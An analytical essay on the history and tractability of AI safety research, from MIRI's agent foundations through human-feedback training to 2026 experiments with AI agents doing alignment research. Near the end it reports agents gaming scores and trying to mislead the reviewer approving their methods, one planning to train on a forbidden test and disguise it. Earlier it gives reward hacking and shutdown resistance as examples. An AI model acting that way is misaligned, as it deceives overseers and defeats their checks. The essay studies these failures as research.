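One topic was how a system can detect that its training data fit more than one rule. Taylor and colleagues illustrate it with a well-known parable about an army that trained a neural network to tell Soviet tanks from American ones. All the pictures of Soviet tanks were taken on a sunny day and all the American ones on a cloudy day, so the network learned to tell bright pictures from dark ones. Researchers on this problem would try to build a classifier that keeps track of several possible rules, such as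 "bright pictures show Soviet tanks" and "tanks with this turret shape are Soviet". When the rules give different answers, as they would for an American tank in sunshine, the classifier requests a label from a person, and that label eliminates the brightness rule.

Existing programs could already do this in simple cases, but their guarantees typically depended on new pictures resembling the old ones, which they might not if the Soviets started disguising their tanks. Taylor and colleagues also wanted much stronger guarantees than usual, for example that a system would make no significant mistakes after a certain period, so being right 95% of the time would not be enough.

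Other topics included designing a system that stops once it has achieved a goal fairly well, and one that can learn what a burrito is from 100 examples without then making absurdly small burritos to save money. These problems are easy to explain and closer to existing AI than questions about a digit of pi, but MIRI made little progress on them. Jessica Taylor, who led the project, moved on to other work within about a year. She thought the problems were simply very hard. The team had chosen them because they seemed important and plausibly solvable, but had no strong intuition that solutions existed. For some of the problems, it wasn't clear what a solution would look like mathematically.

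Judged only by whether researchers could make progress, agent foundations did better, because it had produced logical induction. A focus on machine learning does not by itself make an agenda workable.

The other agenda came out in June 2016. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016) described five ways that a machine learning system could cause an accident, using an imaginary robot that cleans offices:

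- Side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because that is the quickest way to reach the mess.
- Reward hacking: its programmers reward it for seeing no mess, so it switches off its camera.
- Scalable oversight: nobody has time to inspect every room closely, so the robot has to learn from cheaper signals, such as visible dirt.
- Safe exploration: while trying out ways to mop, it puts a wet mop in an electrical socket.
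- Distributional shift: it uses habits from the office in a factory, where they are dangerous.

Amodei and colleagues proposed experiments that researchers could run immediately. To study oversight, they could train a program on a simple control task but reveal the reward on only 10% of attempts, then measure whether it learned nearly as fast as it would if it saw every reward. If it did, they could try Atari games, and then harder tasks in which a person supplied the rewards. To study distributional shift, they could train a speech recogniser on standard recordings and test whether it reported low confidence when it was likely to be wrong about noisy or accented speech. Researchers could find out within a single project that one of these ideas didn't work, which they couldn't do with a theory of ideal reasoning.

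"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had six authors, including all four of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers. So when the advisers rated MIRI's papers as less promising than other safety research, they were partly comparing those papers with their own plans. This is a reason to discount their rating somewhat, but it also shows that they had specific alternatives in mind.

The agenda's weaker part was its relevance to superintelligence. Amodei and colleagues avoided extreme scenarios about superintelligence because they thought these led to imprecise speculation. They expected their problems to matter more as AI became more capable, and believed that work on them would probably help with both short-term and long-term risks. But a method that teaches a robot not to knock over vases may not stop a much more intelligent machine from resisting correction. They also described their ideas about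 side effects as preliminary, and thought that fully solving reward hacking would be very difficult.

### Inferring what a person wants

In inverse reinforcement learning, a program infers a person's goal from their behaviour, on the assumption that they act more or less optimally. Stuart Russell and others developed the idea between 1998 and 2004. In June 2016, *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, by Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, adapted it to the problem of aligning AI with human values.

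"Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning" describes two faults in ordinary inverse reinforcement learning, where a robot works out what people want by watching them. First, a robot that watches people in the morning should learn that they want coffee, but it shouldn't start wanting coffee itself. Second, somebody who makes coffee as efficiently as possible is a poor teacher, because they never stop to show the robot where the spare coffee is or what to do if the pot stays on the hot plate too long.

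Hadfield-Menell and colleagues described a game in which a person and a robot receive the same score, which depends on what the person wants. Only the person knows what that is at the start, so both do well when the person teaches the robot and the robot learns.

In one of their examples, the person makes two office supplies and then the robot makes many more. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that only the person knows. The robot can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.51, so the person very slightly prefers paperclips, and the robot initially treats every value of θ as equally likely.

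A person who considers only their own output makes two paperclips. If the robot treats this as expert behaviour, it concludes that θ is somewhere between 0.5 and 1, uses the average, 0.75, and makes 90 paperclips, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, their own output is worth 0.02 less. But a robot that expects the person to teach it will infer that they have almost no preference between the two, and will make 50 of each, worth 50.

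The approach is relevant to safety because the robot stays unsure what people want and has a reason to find out. Amodei and colleagues noted that it could apply to the shutdown problem on MIRI's agenda, but they thought practical systems that could avoid side effects this way were still a long way off.

One obstacle was the amount of computation. To find the best strategy, the original method considers every possible rule for what the person would do given each goal they might have. With three possible actions and ten possible goals, there are 3¹⁰, or 59,049, such rules for a single step. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) introduced a method that avoids this exponential growth. It also relaxed the assumption that the person acts rationally. Within about two years, researchers had thus stated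 a safety problem precisely, found a serious limitation and reduced it, though on problems much simpler than running an office.

### Learning from comparisons

In June 2017, a team from OpenAI and DeepMind published a paper in which they carried out something close to the last step that Amodei and colleagues had proposed, where a person supplies the rewards. Christiano and Amodei worked on both papers.

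A program that learns by reinforcement tries different actions, receives numerical rewards, and gradually comes to act in ways that earn more. Somebody normally has to write the rule that assigns the rewards, and it is hard to write a rule for a clean table or a good backflip. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, wanted a program to learn the rule from people who can recognise a backflip but can't define one or demonstrate it with a robot's body. Their method has three parts, which run at the same time:

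1. An agent acts in a simulated world and learns to earn as much predicted reward as it can.
2. A person watches pairs of clips of the agent, each one or two seconds long, and says which clip is better, that they are equally good, or that it is impossible to compare them.
3. A reward model, which is a neural network, adjusts its predicted rewards to fit all the comparisons so far.

The reward model predicts a reward for every moment of a clip. If R(A) and R(B) are the totals for clips A and B, the probability that a person prefers A is

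P(A preferred to B) = exp(R(A)) / [exp(R(A)) + exp(R(B))]

where exp(x) is e (about 2.718) raised to the power x. If the totals are equal, the probability is 50%. If A's total is higher by 1, it is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, it is 88%. Training changes the predicted rewards so that the choices people actually made become as probable as possible. The formula follows a 1952 paper by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry, and chess ratings rest on a similar idea. Because people sometimes make mistakes even when the answer is obvious, Christiano and colleagues assumed that 10% of answers were random, so their predictions never rise above 95%.

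"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" tested its method on eight simulated robotics tasks, using 700 human comparisons of short clips for each. Without seeing the true reward, the agents did nearly as well as agents that received it. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which took 5,500 comparisons each. The agents learned a lot in most games but never learned to beat the first level of Q*bert, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. In the driving game Enduro, human feedback worked better than training a standard algorithm on the game's own score, because people rewarded any progress towards overtaking another car.

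People took three to five seconds on average to answer a question, so each experiment needed between 30 minutes and five hours of their time. Five hours at the American minimum wage cost about $36, not much more than the $25 of computing for an Atari game. Christiano and colleagues also taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips, a task for which nobody had written a reward function, using 900 comparisons and less than an hour of human time.

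The evidence has some gaps. Each robotics result with real human feedback came from a single run. One of the researchers, rather than an outside contractor, gave the feedback on two of the tasks, and the researchers also supplied it for the backflip. But the experiment revealed a fault that theorists had worried about. When the researchers gathered all the comparisons at the start of training, the agent playing Pong sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept the ball in play endlessly. It was earning the reward that the model predicted, but the model had captured only part of what people wanted. Asking for new comparisons throughout training worked much better. Karnofsky had complained in 2012 that work on Friendly AI gave researchers no such chance to learn from failure.

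Soon after this paper appeared, Dewey published his estimate that learning from people was 75% likely to be more promising than HRAD. By then, researchers had shown that learning from people could work, though only on tasks where people could usually see whether the agent had done well.

### From simulated robots to language models

Developers now use much the same method to train large language models, the systems behind AI chatbots. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual procedure. A model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection of documents, then learns to imitate good answers to questions. Next, people compare pairs of answers. If the question is how to write to a professor about a late assignment, for example, they might prefer a polite apology to an answer saying that professors just have to deal with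 it. A reward model learns from these choices with the same formula, and reinforcement learning then trains the language model to give answers that the reward model scores highly.

A common version also penalises the model for moving too far from where it started. In the standard mathematical treatment, an answer's best new probability is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β), where r is the answer's reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. If two answers start out equally likely and one scores higher by 1, the model should give the better-scoring answer 73% of the time with β = 1, and more than 99% of the time with β = 0.2. A weaker penalty therefore makes the model follow the reward model more closely, including any mistakes in it.

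Zeng and colleagues report that models generally follow instructions well after this training and can avoid toxic answers. *A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) calls the method the de facto standard and credits it with turning the abstract goal of alignment into "a tractable optimization problem". "Tractable" here means that developers can carry out the training, which can be true of a method that removes very little of the risk.

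Its limits are also well known, and *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) lists several. People can't always judge complicated work accurately. A reward model may poorly represent groups with different values. Reinforcement learning can exploit faults in the reward or encourage a system to seek power. Alignment may also be superficial, so that a model gives the answers people like without following the values behind them, which makes it hard to tell whether the training has worked.

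The formula is partly responsible for the problem with different values. If 60% of people prefer answer A and 40% prefer answer B, the best-fitting reward for A is about 0.4 higher than the reward for B. The formula treats the 40% as random variation around a shared preference. A model that learns only to maximise the reward will then give everyone answer A.

For catastrophic risk, the most serious limit of learning from comparisons is that it relies on people to recognise good work. It makes their limited time go further but doesn't improve their judgement. Anybody can judge a backflip, but a reviewer who misses a hidden fault in a long computer program written by an AI may prefer it to a sounder program that looks worse. The comparison will then reward the wrong behaviour. The method is therefore least reliable when AI is doing things that people can't check, which is the situation that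 worried Bostrom and MIRI.

### Safer systems or faster development

Human feedback also made AI more useful. Amodei and colleagues wrote that a good way to learn from occasional rewards would probably help reinforcement learning "independent of its relevance to safety". Christiano and colleagues argued in their introduction that overcoming the difficulty of specifying goals could greatly expand the impact of deep reinforcement learning, and that communicating people's real goals would be a significant step towards addressing concerns about misaligned AI.

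People who think the method did harm can point out that it made language models easier to sell, because a program that answers questions and follows instructions is more marketable than one that merely continues a text. Sales pay for larger models and attract competitors. If dangerous AI arrives sooner as a result, researchers will have less time to prepare for it. The 2025 survey credits reinforcement learning in general with improving both the reasoning and the alignment of language models, so the two kinds of progress are difficult to separate.

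People who count this training method as safety progress can reply that an AI is useful largely because it does what its users want, and that getting AI to do this was the original problem. If developers would have built large language models anyway, they would have had less control over them without this training. The method also gave safety researchers something to test, including its failures.

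Suppose, with invented numbers, that human feedback cuts the risk from advanced AI by 10% but also makes advanced AI arrive sooner, and that each year of preparation lost this way would have cut the remaining risk by 5%. If advanced AI arrives one year sooner, the risk still falls by about 5% overall. At two years, the gain and the loss roughly cancel, and at three, the risk is about 5% higher than without the method. Nobody knows the real numbers, so people who agree about everything the method has done for today's chatbots could still disagree about whether it has made a catastrophe more or less likely.

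Companies had strong commercial reasons to make their models follow instructions, and the basic idea had already been published. If somebody else would have developed the method a year or two later, the safety researchers deserve less blame for speeding up AI and less credit for making it safer.

Training AI with human feedback has made present systems easier to control. It is much weaker evidence that early safety research reduced the risk of catastrophe, because that depends on how the method affected the pace of development and whether it will work when people can no longer judge the results.

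### Whether the cause was tractable all along

The work from 2015 to 2017 might show that AI safety had been tractable for years and that hardly anybody had looked. The formula for comparisons dates from 1952 and inverse reinforcement learning from 1998, and the game that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues built on the latter did not need deep learning. In 2011 and 2012, several academic groups were already working on how programs could learn from human ratings or rankings. Christiano and colleagues say their algorithm follows the same basic approach as one Riad Akrour and colleagues published in 2012. A donor who looked beyond the Singularity Institute then could have paid some of these academics to think about safety.

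Critics could answer that the early versions worked only on much simpler problems.

| | Akrour and colleagues, 2012–2014 | Christiano and colleagues, 2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | Four degrees of freedom, or small discrete problems | Simulated robots with dozens of degrees of freedom, and Atari games |
| What people compared | Whole attempts at a task | Clips of one or two seconds |
| Basis for the rewards | Features that people wrote by hand | A neural network that learned its own |
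| Human effort | About a hundredth as many comparisons | About 100 times as many comparisons, in less than 10 times the human time |

Deep learning accounts for much of the difference. Nobody had to write down which features of an Atari screen mattered, because the network could learn them. Amodei and colleagues similarly argued that researchers had paid little attention to side effects and reward hacking because these problems seldom cause trouble until agents and their environments become fairly complex. Even Soares and Fallenstein had expected most safety research to be done only once working designs existed.

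For learning from human feedback, the critics were therefore mostly right about 2012. Extra money might have paid for more small experiments, but it could not have bought the neural networks. Once they existed, more money might have shortened the delay before they were used for this work. Researchers had trained neural networks to play Atari games by 2013, four years before the experiment with comparisons. But Christiano and colleagues relied on learning algorithms from 2015 and 2016, so the avoidable delay may have been only a year or two.

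Safety research had to wait for something to experiment on, but not for the dangerous technology itself. AI more capable than people still did not exist in 2017, when researchers first tried the method on simulated robots. The method later carried over to language models, which are very different systems. Nobody yet knows whether it will also carry over to systems that people can't supervise.

80,000 Hours published its first profile of AI risk in April 2016, shortly before both of that year's agendas and the paper on cooperative learning. Someone who put AI first in 2012 was betting on research that hardly anyone had described. Karnofsky's advice in 2012, to put the money in a fund and wait, would have let a donor pay for these projects when they appeared. Donations helped in at least one case, when a Future of Life Institute grant supported Christiano while he worked on *Concrete Problems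 in AI Safety*. But many of the other researchers worked for Google, OpenAI or DeepMind and needed donations less.

In 2020, Ben Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, was still calling for more effort to assess how tractable different ways of influencing AI's future were. He thought technical safety was probably more tractable than some other long-term problems with AI, such as society getting permanently stuck in a bad state. Some amount of research, even if very large, would probably be enough to make AI safe. Avoiding a permanent bad state might require international institutions far stronger than any that have existed, and building them might face obstacles that no amount of research could remove.

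This is a reason to prefer safety research to some other work on AI, but it doesn't establish how much research is enough. In Cotton-Barratt's model, raising the highest plausible cost of a solution from $10 billion to $10 trillion lowers the chance of success per doubling of spending only from 7.5% to 4.3%, because he still assumes that some amount of money will solve the problem. Garfinkel made the same assumption about technical safety. Researchers have made progress on parts of the problem in experiments on Atari games and chatbots, but those experiments cannot show that the rest has a solution.

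## How the early theoretical work looks in hindsight

In 2016, donors had to guess whether MIRI's theoretical research would eventually make AI safer. MIRI has since published several assessments of its own, which went from hopeful in 2018 to very pessimistic by 2024. The bluntest is about a later programme whose results MIRI mostly kept private, not about the papers that Open Philanthropy's reviewers read.

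### The private research of 2017 to 2020

MIRI's *2018 Update*, which Soares wrote with other staff, describes projects that MIRI began in 2017 alongside its work on agent foundations. The most ambitious aimed to replace gradient descent, the procedure that trains a neural network by making many small corrections to it. Nobody designs the resulting network, so people struggle to explain how it works. MIRI wanted a method that was as widely applicable but that people could understand and direct from the start. It was not trying to make the method faster or easier to use than machine learning, which left it unclear why a company would adopt it.

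Soares argued that the research was tractable "here and now". He said that MIRI had some history of clearing up confusion ("according to me, at least"), that its staff had a taste for fundamental questions, and that ideas from one project increasingly helped with another. He added that engineers could also contribute, whereas agent foundations had needed an unusual kind of mathematician. Outsiders could check very little of this. Soares also reported that nobody on the team expected the research "to die soon".

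MIRI also decided to keep most of its results private unless it had a specific reason to release them, partly because they might speed up AI. It could not tell in advance which results would do so, and Soares illustrated the problem with two older ideas. Interval arithmetic tracks a computer's rounding errors by storing a lower and an upper bound for each number. This makes calculations more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing a result like it would be safe. Probability theory can't recognise a cat in a photograph by itself, but it helped people invent the programs that do.

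The policy made MIRI harder to assess, as Soares acknowledged. In 2016, Open Philanthropy had wanted a case for the research that would be easier to evaluate within two years, but it now had less to evaluate. The *2018 Update* also weakened another reason for funding MIRI. Dewey had expected early grants to help mainly through the people they attracted and trained, but Soares wrote that MIRI was no longer trying to build the field and was "simply and only" trying to make progress on the core problems.

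The early theoretical work made disappointing progress. In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the project he had been most excited about had "largely failed", meaning that he and Yudkowsky no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main work. He did not know whether MIRI had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. If MIRI carried it out badly, another team might still succeed. The failure counts against similar projects if the theory was wrong, and against a much wider range of theoretical work if the subject was too difficult. Outsiders could not tell which explanation was right because MIRI had kept the details private.

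Soares also blamed the pace of the work. He thought alignment researchers faced a deadline, so a slow project could be worth abandoning even if it might eventually succeed. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* said MIRI was scaling the projects back and looking for "new angles of attack". The failure did not make MIRI's leaders more hopeful about other people's research.

Agent foundations survived this round of cuts. MIRI's public work that year included infra-Bayesianism, a theory by Kosoy and Alex Appel about how to reason when the truth may not be among the explanations one is considering. An Open Philanthropy adviser who was sceptical of such research had raised almost the same problem in 2016, suspecting that even a very large range of explanations would be subtly wrong.

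### The turn to policy

In its 2024 strategy update, MIRI said that policy and public communication would probably take priority over research. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people. MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) explains that it had become more pessimistic about solving alignment in time and relatively more hopeful about an international agreement. After the release of ChatGPT, the public and policymakers had taken the risk more seriously than MIRI expected. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but it knew of no plan with better odds.

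| Period | MIRI's main focus | Why MIRI moved on |
|---|---|---|
| 2006–2012 | Building communities concerned with existential risk and clear thinking | It turned to technical research |
| 2013–2016 | Agent foundations and helping the wider field start well | It had new ideas that engineers could work on |
| 2017–2020 | Private, engineering-heavy research | The work "largely failed" |
| From 2023 | Policy and public communication | |

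A footnote to the update is more relevant to tractability than the change of strategy. Soares and Yudkowsky believed that people should not attempt technical alignment with their present mental abilities, and that humanity should first find ways to make people more intelligent and leave the problem to them. They had come to doubt that anyone could do the research in time, which is more pessimistic than anything Karnofsky wrote in 2012. He had doubted their institute's approach but expected better tools to help.

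Lisa Thiergart of MIRI disagreed in another footnote. She wrote that research was MIRI's greater advantage in the medium to long term, and that MIRI should do more experimental work and more research on safety standards. She thought regulators and AI companies were more likely to respond to strong technical evidence than to philosophical arguments.

The agent foundations team left MIRI at the end of June 2024. MIRI praised the team's work but said that Soares and Yudkowsky, who had set it up, increasingly doubted that such research would produce significant results soon enough. In August, Abram Demski (2024) wrote in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* that he had been out of a job for just over a month and had not yet secured a grant.

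Defenders of the research thought MIRI was giving up too early. One commenter on the strategy update estimated that only 10 to 20 people had ever tried an original approach to alignment, many of them with similar assumptions. The commenter compared them to 19th-century physicists, who spent decades looking for the ether, a substance that was supposed to carry light. Progress seemed impossible until Einstein dropped the assumption that light needed one. If alignment researchers share a similar mistaken assumption, a few people who think differently might make a lot of progress very quickly.

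This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks MIRI's failure proves the problem can't be solved. It is less useful to a donor because, if it is right, there would be no visible progress before the breakthrough, and for years the donor couldn't tell a field that was about to succeed from one that never would.

### Checking the reviewers' prediction

In 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers agreed that MIRI's theory was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. All of today's leading AI systems use deep learning, but whether it will lead to transformative AI by 2036 is still unknown.

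In autumn 2023, MIRI asked most of its researchers when they expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of thinking. The median answer was nine years, or 2032. AGI is not quite the same as transformative AI, but the typical MIRI researcher by then expected roughly the situation in which the advisers had thought MIRI's theory would be least useful.

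In the *2018 Update*, Soares wrote that if deep learning was already close to AGI, most of the potential impact of MIRI's research would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. He also wrote that machine learning researchers "aren't running around using logical induction" and weren't supposed to be. Logical induction mattered to him because a few years earlier nobody could write down any sensible theory of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims. He compared such results to Michael Faraday's laboratory notebooks on electricity and magnetism, which were of little use to most people until James Clerk Maxwell turned their ideas into a few equations.

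That comparison explains why nobody was using the theory in 2018, but it also implies that somebody still had to do the equivalent of Maxwell's work before companies built dangerous AI. By 2024, MIRI's leaders no longer expected this to happen in time.

The advisers' prediction therefore looks good so far, but only the part about MIRI. They thought HRAD was less promising than other safety research, while MIRI's leaders came to think that nearly all safety research was hopeless. The two sides now largely agree about HRAD's prospects but still disagree about the alternatives.

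If HRAD never helps, that would not show that funding it was a mistake when donors made the decision. In 2017, Dewey put the chance that it would significantly help at about 10%. If an optimist had put it at 50%, failure would be only 1.8 times as likely on Dewey's view (90%) as on the optimist's (50%). Someone who had been evenly split between the two views should then be about 64% confident in Dewey's.

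Theory also appealed to researchers outside MIRI. Christiano's experiments with human feedback were a large part of the case for practical research, but he later turned to mathematical work on what he calls heuristic arguments. *Nobody's on the ball on AGI alignment* objects to this work on the familiar grounds that almost all progress in deep learning has come from experiments, "often via dumb hacks and intuitions", and so progress in aligning it will probably come the same way.

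### Problems that lasted longer than the theory

The *2018 Update* lists what Soares considered MIRI's main contributions. Some are theorems, but others are only statements of problems. For example, Soares claimed credit for an early statement of corrigibility, an AI's willingness to let people correct it or shut it down, but not for a solution. Corrigibility includes the shutdown problem from MIRI's 2014 agenda.

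As Yudkowsky had argued, stating a problem clearly can be valuable even before anybody solves it. Before people had the idea of corrigibility, somebody might have said "we could just unplug it" and considered the matter closed. Soares gave that remark as an example of how confused conversations about AI risk were in 1998. Somebody who knows the shutdown problem will ask whether the machine has a reason to prevent the unplugging, and an engineer can turn that question into a test. The test needs a machine that acts on its own, but not logical induction or any other theory of ideal reasoning.

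How much credit MIRI deserves for describing the shutdown problem early depends on how long others would have taken to notice it. If AI systems begin to interfere with their own shutdown, engineers will notice without having read MIRI's agenda, and the early description will have saved them perhaps a few months. It is worth much more if the first time a machine resists correction could be one that people can't recover from.

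Deception is a similar case. Researchers can now measure several kinds of deception in language models and train them to deceive less. But the 2014 agenda's warning about tricks that no definition covers still applies, because researchers can only measure the kinds of deception they have thought of.

### AI agents that do safety research

The best recent evidence that some safety research is tractable comes from experiments in which AI systems did the research. In 2026, *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues) asked AI agents to find ways of training a strong model with supervision from a weaker one, and reported that the agents outperformed human researchers. Later that year, in August, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) gave agents a wider task. It asked agents running on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8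 to train each of ten known language model faults out of a small model. The faults included deception, power seeking and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief).

Five agents worked on each fault in parallel. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it and submitted the code to an AI monitor for approval. It then had about 30 minutes on one high-end processor to train the model. The agents saw their scores, read each other's results and tried again, for up to 48 hours. They could not copy answers from a stronger model or train on test questions.

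Chen and colleagues measured how far each method moved a model towards a perfect score. A method that raises a model's score on a test from 40% to 85% closes 45 of the 60 missing points, or 75% of the gap. For each fault, they combined the results of three to five tests using a geometric mean, which is lower than an ordinary average when results are uneven. A method that closes 90% of the gap on two tests and 10% on a third has an ordinary average of 63% but a geometric mean of 43%. A method that makes no progress on one test scores zero overall.

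Anthropic's *Automated researchers mitigate alignment failures* reports that the agents closed 26% to 96% of the gap, depending on the fault. For all ten faults, the leading method also improved the model's results on a test the agents had never been told about. The methods that Chen and colleagues selected for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, and usually reduced bad behaviour in simulated conversations where another AI tried to provoke it. When agents optimised for only one test, the improvement did not carry over to others.

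The agents' advantage over human researchers is smaller than it first looks. Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours each. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap, while six human researchers closed 20% on average. But the agents' figure comes from the best method in each run, and the researchers' figure is an average over all their ideas. When Anthropic compares the best method with the best human idea, the agents' advantage is 20%.

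The agents could also learn from their failures, while the researchers had to submit an idea without trying it. Each search produced roughly 150 scored methods, so luck inflated the best score. If all 150 were equally good and their scores varied randomly with a standard deviation of 3 points, the winner would look about 8 points better than it was. Chen and colleagues acknowledge both problems and do not treat the result as a direct contest.

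The difference in cost is harder to dismiss. An agent costs about $4 an hour to run, and the researchers received $150 an hour. The agents needed 6.4 hours on average to beat the best human idea, so running five of them for that long would have cost about $130, not counting the processors. A researcher who used all eight hours cost $1,200. The agents did no better when Chen and colleagues gave them a human idea to start from.

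In a further trial, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, taken before most of Anthropic's alignment training. After 60 hours it had closed 65% of the gap, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. This is a first hint that a weaker AI could help align a stronger one, which automated safety research depends on. However, the agent was optimising for the same kind of simulated conversation that produced the score, and the trial covered only the ten faults.

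Chen and colleagues also searched the agents' records for cheating and found it in 39 of 1,601 cases, or 2.4%. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model in case it scored higher by chance. Eight had tried to mislead the reviewer who approved their methods. One of them planned to imitate a sycophancy test in its training data, which was against the rules, and to "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". None of the methods that Chen and colleagues reported came from cheating. They could catch the cheating because the agents wrote down their plans, which a more careful agent might not do.

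### Faults that nobody can measure

The paper was first published as *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*. The later title, which drops "reliably" and adds "well-characterized", is more accurate. The agents succeeded because someone had already decided what counted as deception and written tests for it.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK government's AI Security Institute, argues that the results of the most important safety work cannot be tested directly. Before a company releases a very capable AI, somebody has to judge whether the available evidence shows that it is safe. Testing that judgement directly would mean putting the AI in a position to cause a catastrophe and waiting to see what it does.

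Combining the evidence is difficult even if every study is correct. Suppose three studies each suggest that an AI is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being misleading. If their errors are independent, the chance that all three are misleading is 1 in 1,000. If all three rely on the same mistaken assumption, it could be as high as 1 in 10. Studies are more likely to share mistakes when copies of one AI model carry them all out. Training adds to the problem because an AI that learns from human approval will tend to keep the errors that people don't notice.

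In most sciences, experiments eventually expose such errors. Bowkis and colleagues also use the example of the ether, which physicists accepted for decades until experiments and Einstein's theory led them to abandon it. The commenter who defended MIRI's research took the example as a reason for hope, since one new idea could transform the field. Bowkis and colleagues take it as a warning, because a field that is wrong about the safety of a superintelligent AI may not have decades to find out.

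This conclusion does not depend on the AI trying to deceive anyone. The early theorists have held up well on this point, since MIRI's 2014 agenda kept to problems that people could not safely hand over to an AI. Karnofsky's prediction that better AI would make early safety work "moot" has also come partly true, but only for faults that people can measure. He expected the help to come from tools that leave every action to a person, whereas the 2026 agents wrote code and trained models by themselves.

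John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, made a broader complaint in December 2024 in *The Field of AI Alignment*, which opens with the story of a drunk man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because he can see there. Wentworth had hoped that alignment research would settle on shared methods and then speed up, but he now considered that hope "basically dead".

The streetlight comparison fits the August 2026 experiment quite well, since Chen and colleagues chose their ten faults partly because public tests for them existed. It also fits MIRI, which devoted most of its 2014 agenda to HRAD for a similar reason. Every researcher has to begin with something they can make progress on, so a critic also needs to show that the important problems are elsewhere. The faults Chen and colleagues studied do occur in systems that millions of people use.

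Some people in the field go further and argue that fixing obvious faults can do harm. A company may hesitate to release an AI with an obvious fault. If researchers fix that fault in one year instead of three, the company may release the AI two years earlier, and people will have two fewer years to find hidden dangers. On this view, explaining a hidden danger to the people who decide on releases is worth almost as much as removing it.

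This argument depends on companies waiting to release an AI until they have fixed the faults they know about. If they would release it anyway, fixing an obvious fault simply makes it safer. Work on obvious faults may also give researchers the skills they need for hidden ones. Still, if the argument is right, the least technical part of MIRI's early work deserves some credit. The first achievement on Soares's list was "today's understanding that AI accident risk is important", and much of that understanding came from essays and conferences rather than theorems.

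### Early work, later work or waiting

The August 2026 experiment draws most on research published after 2016. On power seeking, 95% of the agents' methods used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers and grew out of 2017 experiments with human comparisons. On sycophancy, 98% trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, which builds on work from 2023. In a separate trial on sycophancy, the agents' result fell from 29.4% of the gap to 20.7% when Chen and colleagues removed the survey of earlier research, though they ran each version only once.

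A donor who followed Karnofsky's advice in 2012 and put the money in a fund could now buy research on measurable faults at $4 an hour instead of $150, or about 37 times as many hours per dollar. This supports Ord's 2014 guess that specific early research might be worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But not everybody could have waited, because the agents relied on tests and methods that people had spent years developing, and on safety researchers who knew which faults to look for.

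Nobody could have known most of this in 2012, when language models of this kind did not exist and a donor could not have foreseen AI agents doing safety research for $4 an hour. The donor could still have known that the Singularity Institute had no way to test its ideas, and that it was hard to say what another dollar would buy. By 2016, Open Philanthropy's advisers could see how fast deep learning was improving, and they named practical research that they thought was better than MIRI's. Their preference for it was reasonable given what they knew at the time.

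Waiting looks much less attractive for theory. In the *2018 Update*, Soares suspected that researchers would have to clear up their confusions in a certain order, because they could make sense of some only after resolving others. Ord's argument for starting early applies to this kind of work, which extra money later cannot speed up much. But MIRI had been working on agent foundations full-time since 2013, and eleven years later its leaders thought there was too little time left. If they are right about how long the theory would take, 2013 was already too late to begin. That would justify their urgency, but it would also mean that the agenda was less tractable than they had hoped.

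One defender of the agent foundations team wanted its research to be ready for when AI systems could help finish it. Bowkis and colleagues say that proving a mathematical result has clear standards of success, so AI may well be able to supply the proofs. But people would still have to decide which theorems matter for safety, and Open Philanthropy's advisers doubted the relevance of MIRI's theorems even when they admired the mathematics.
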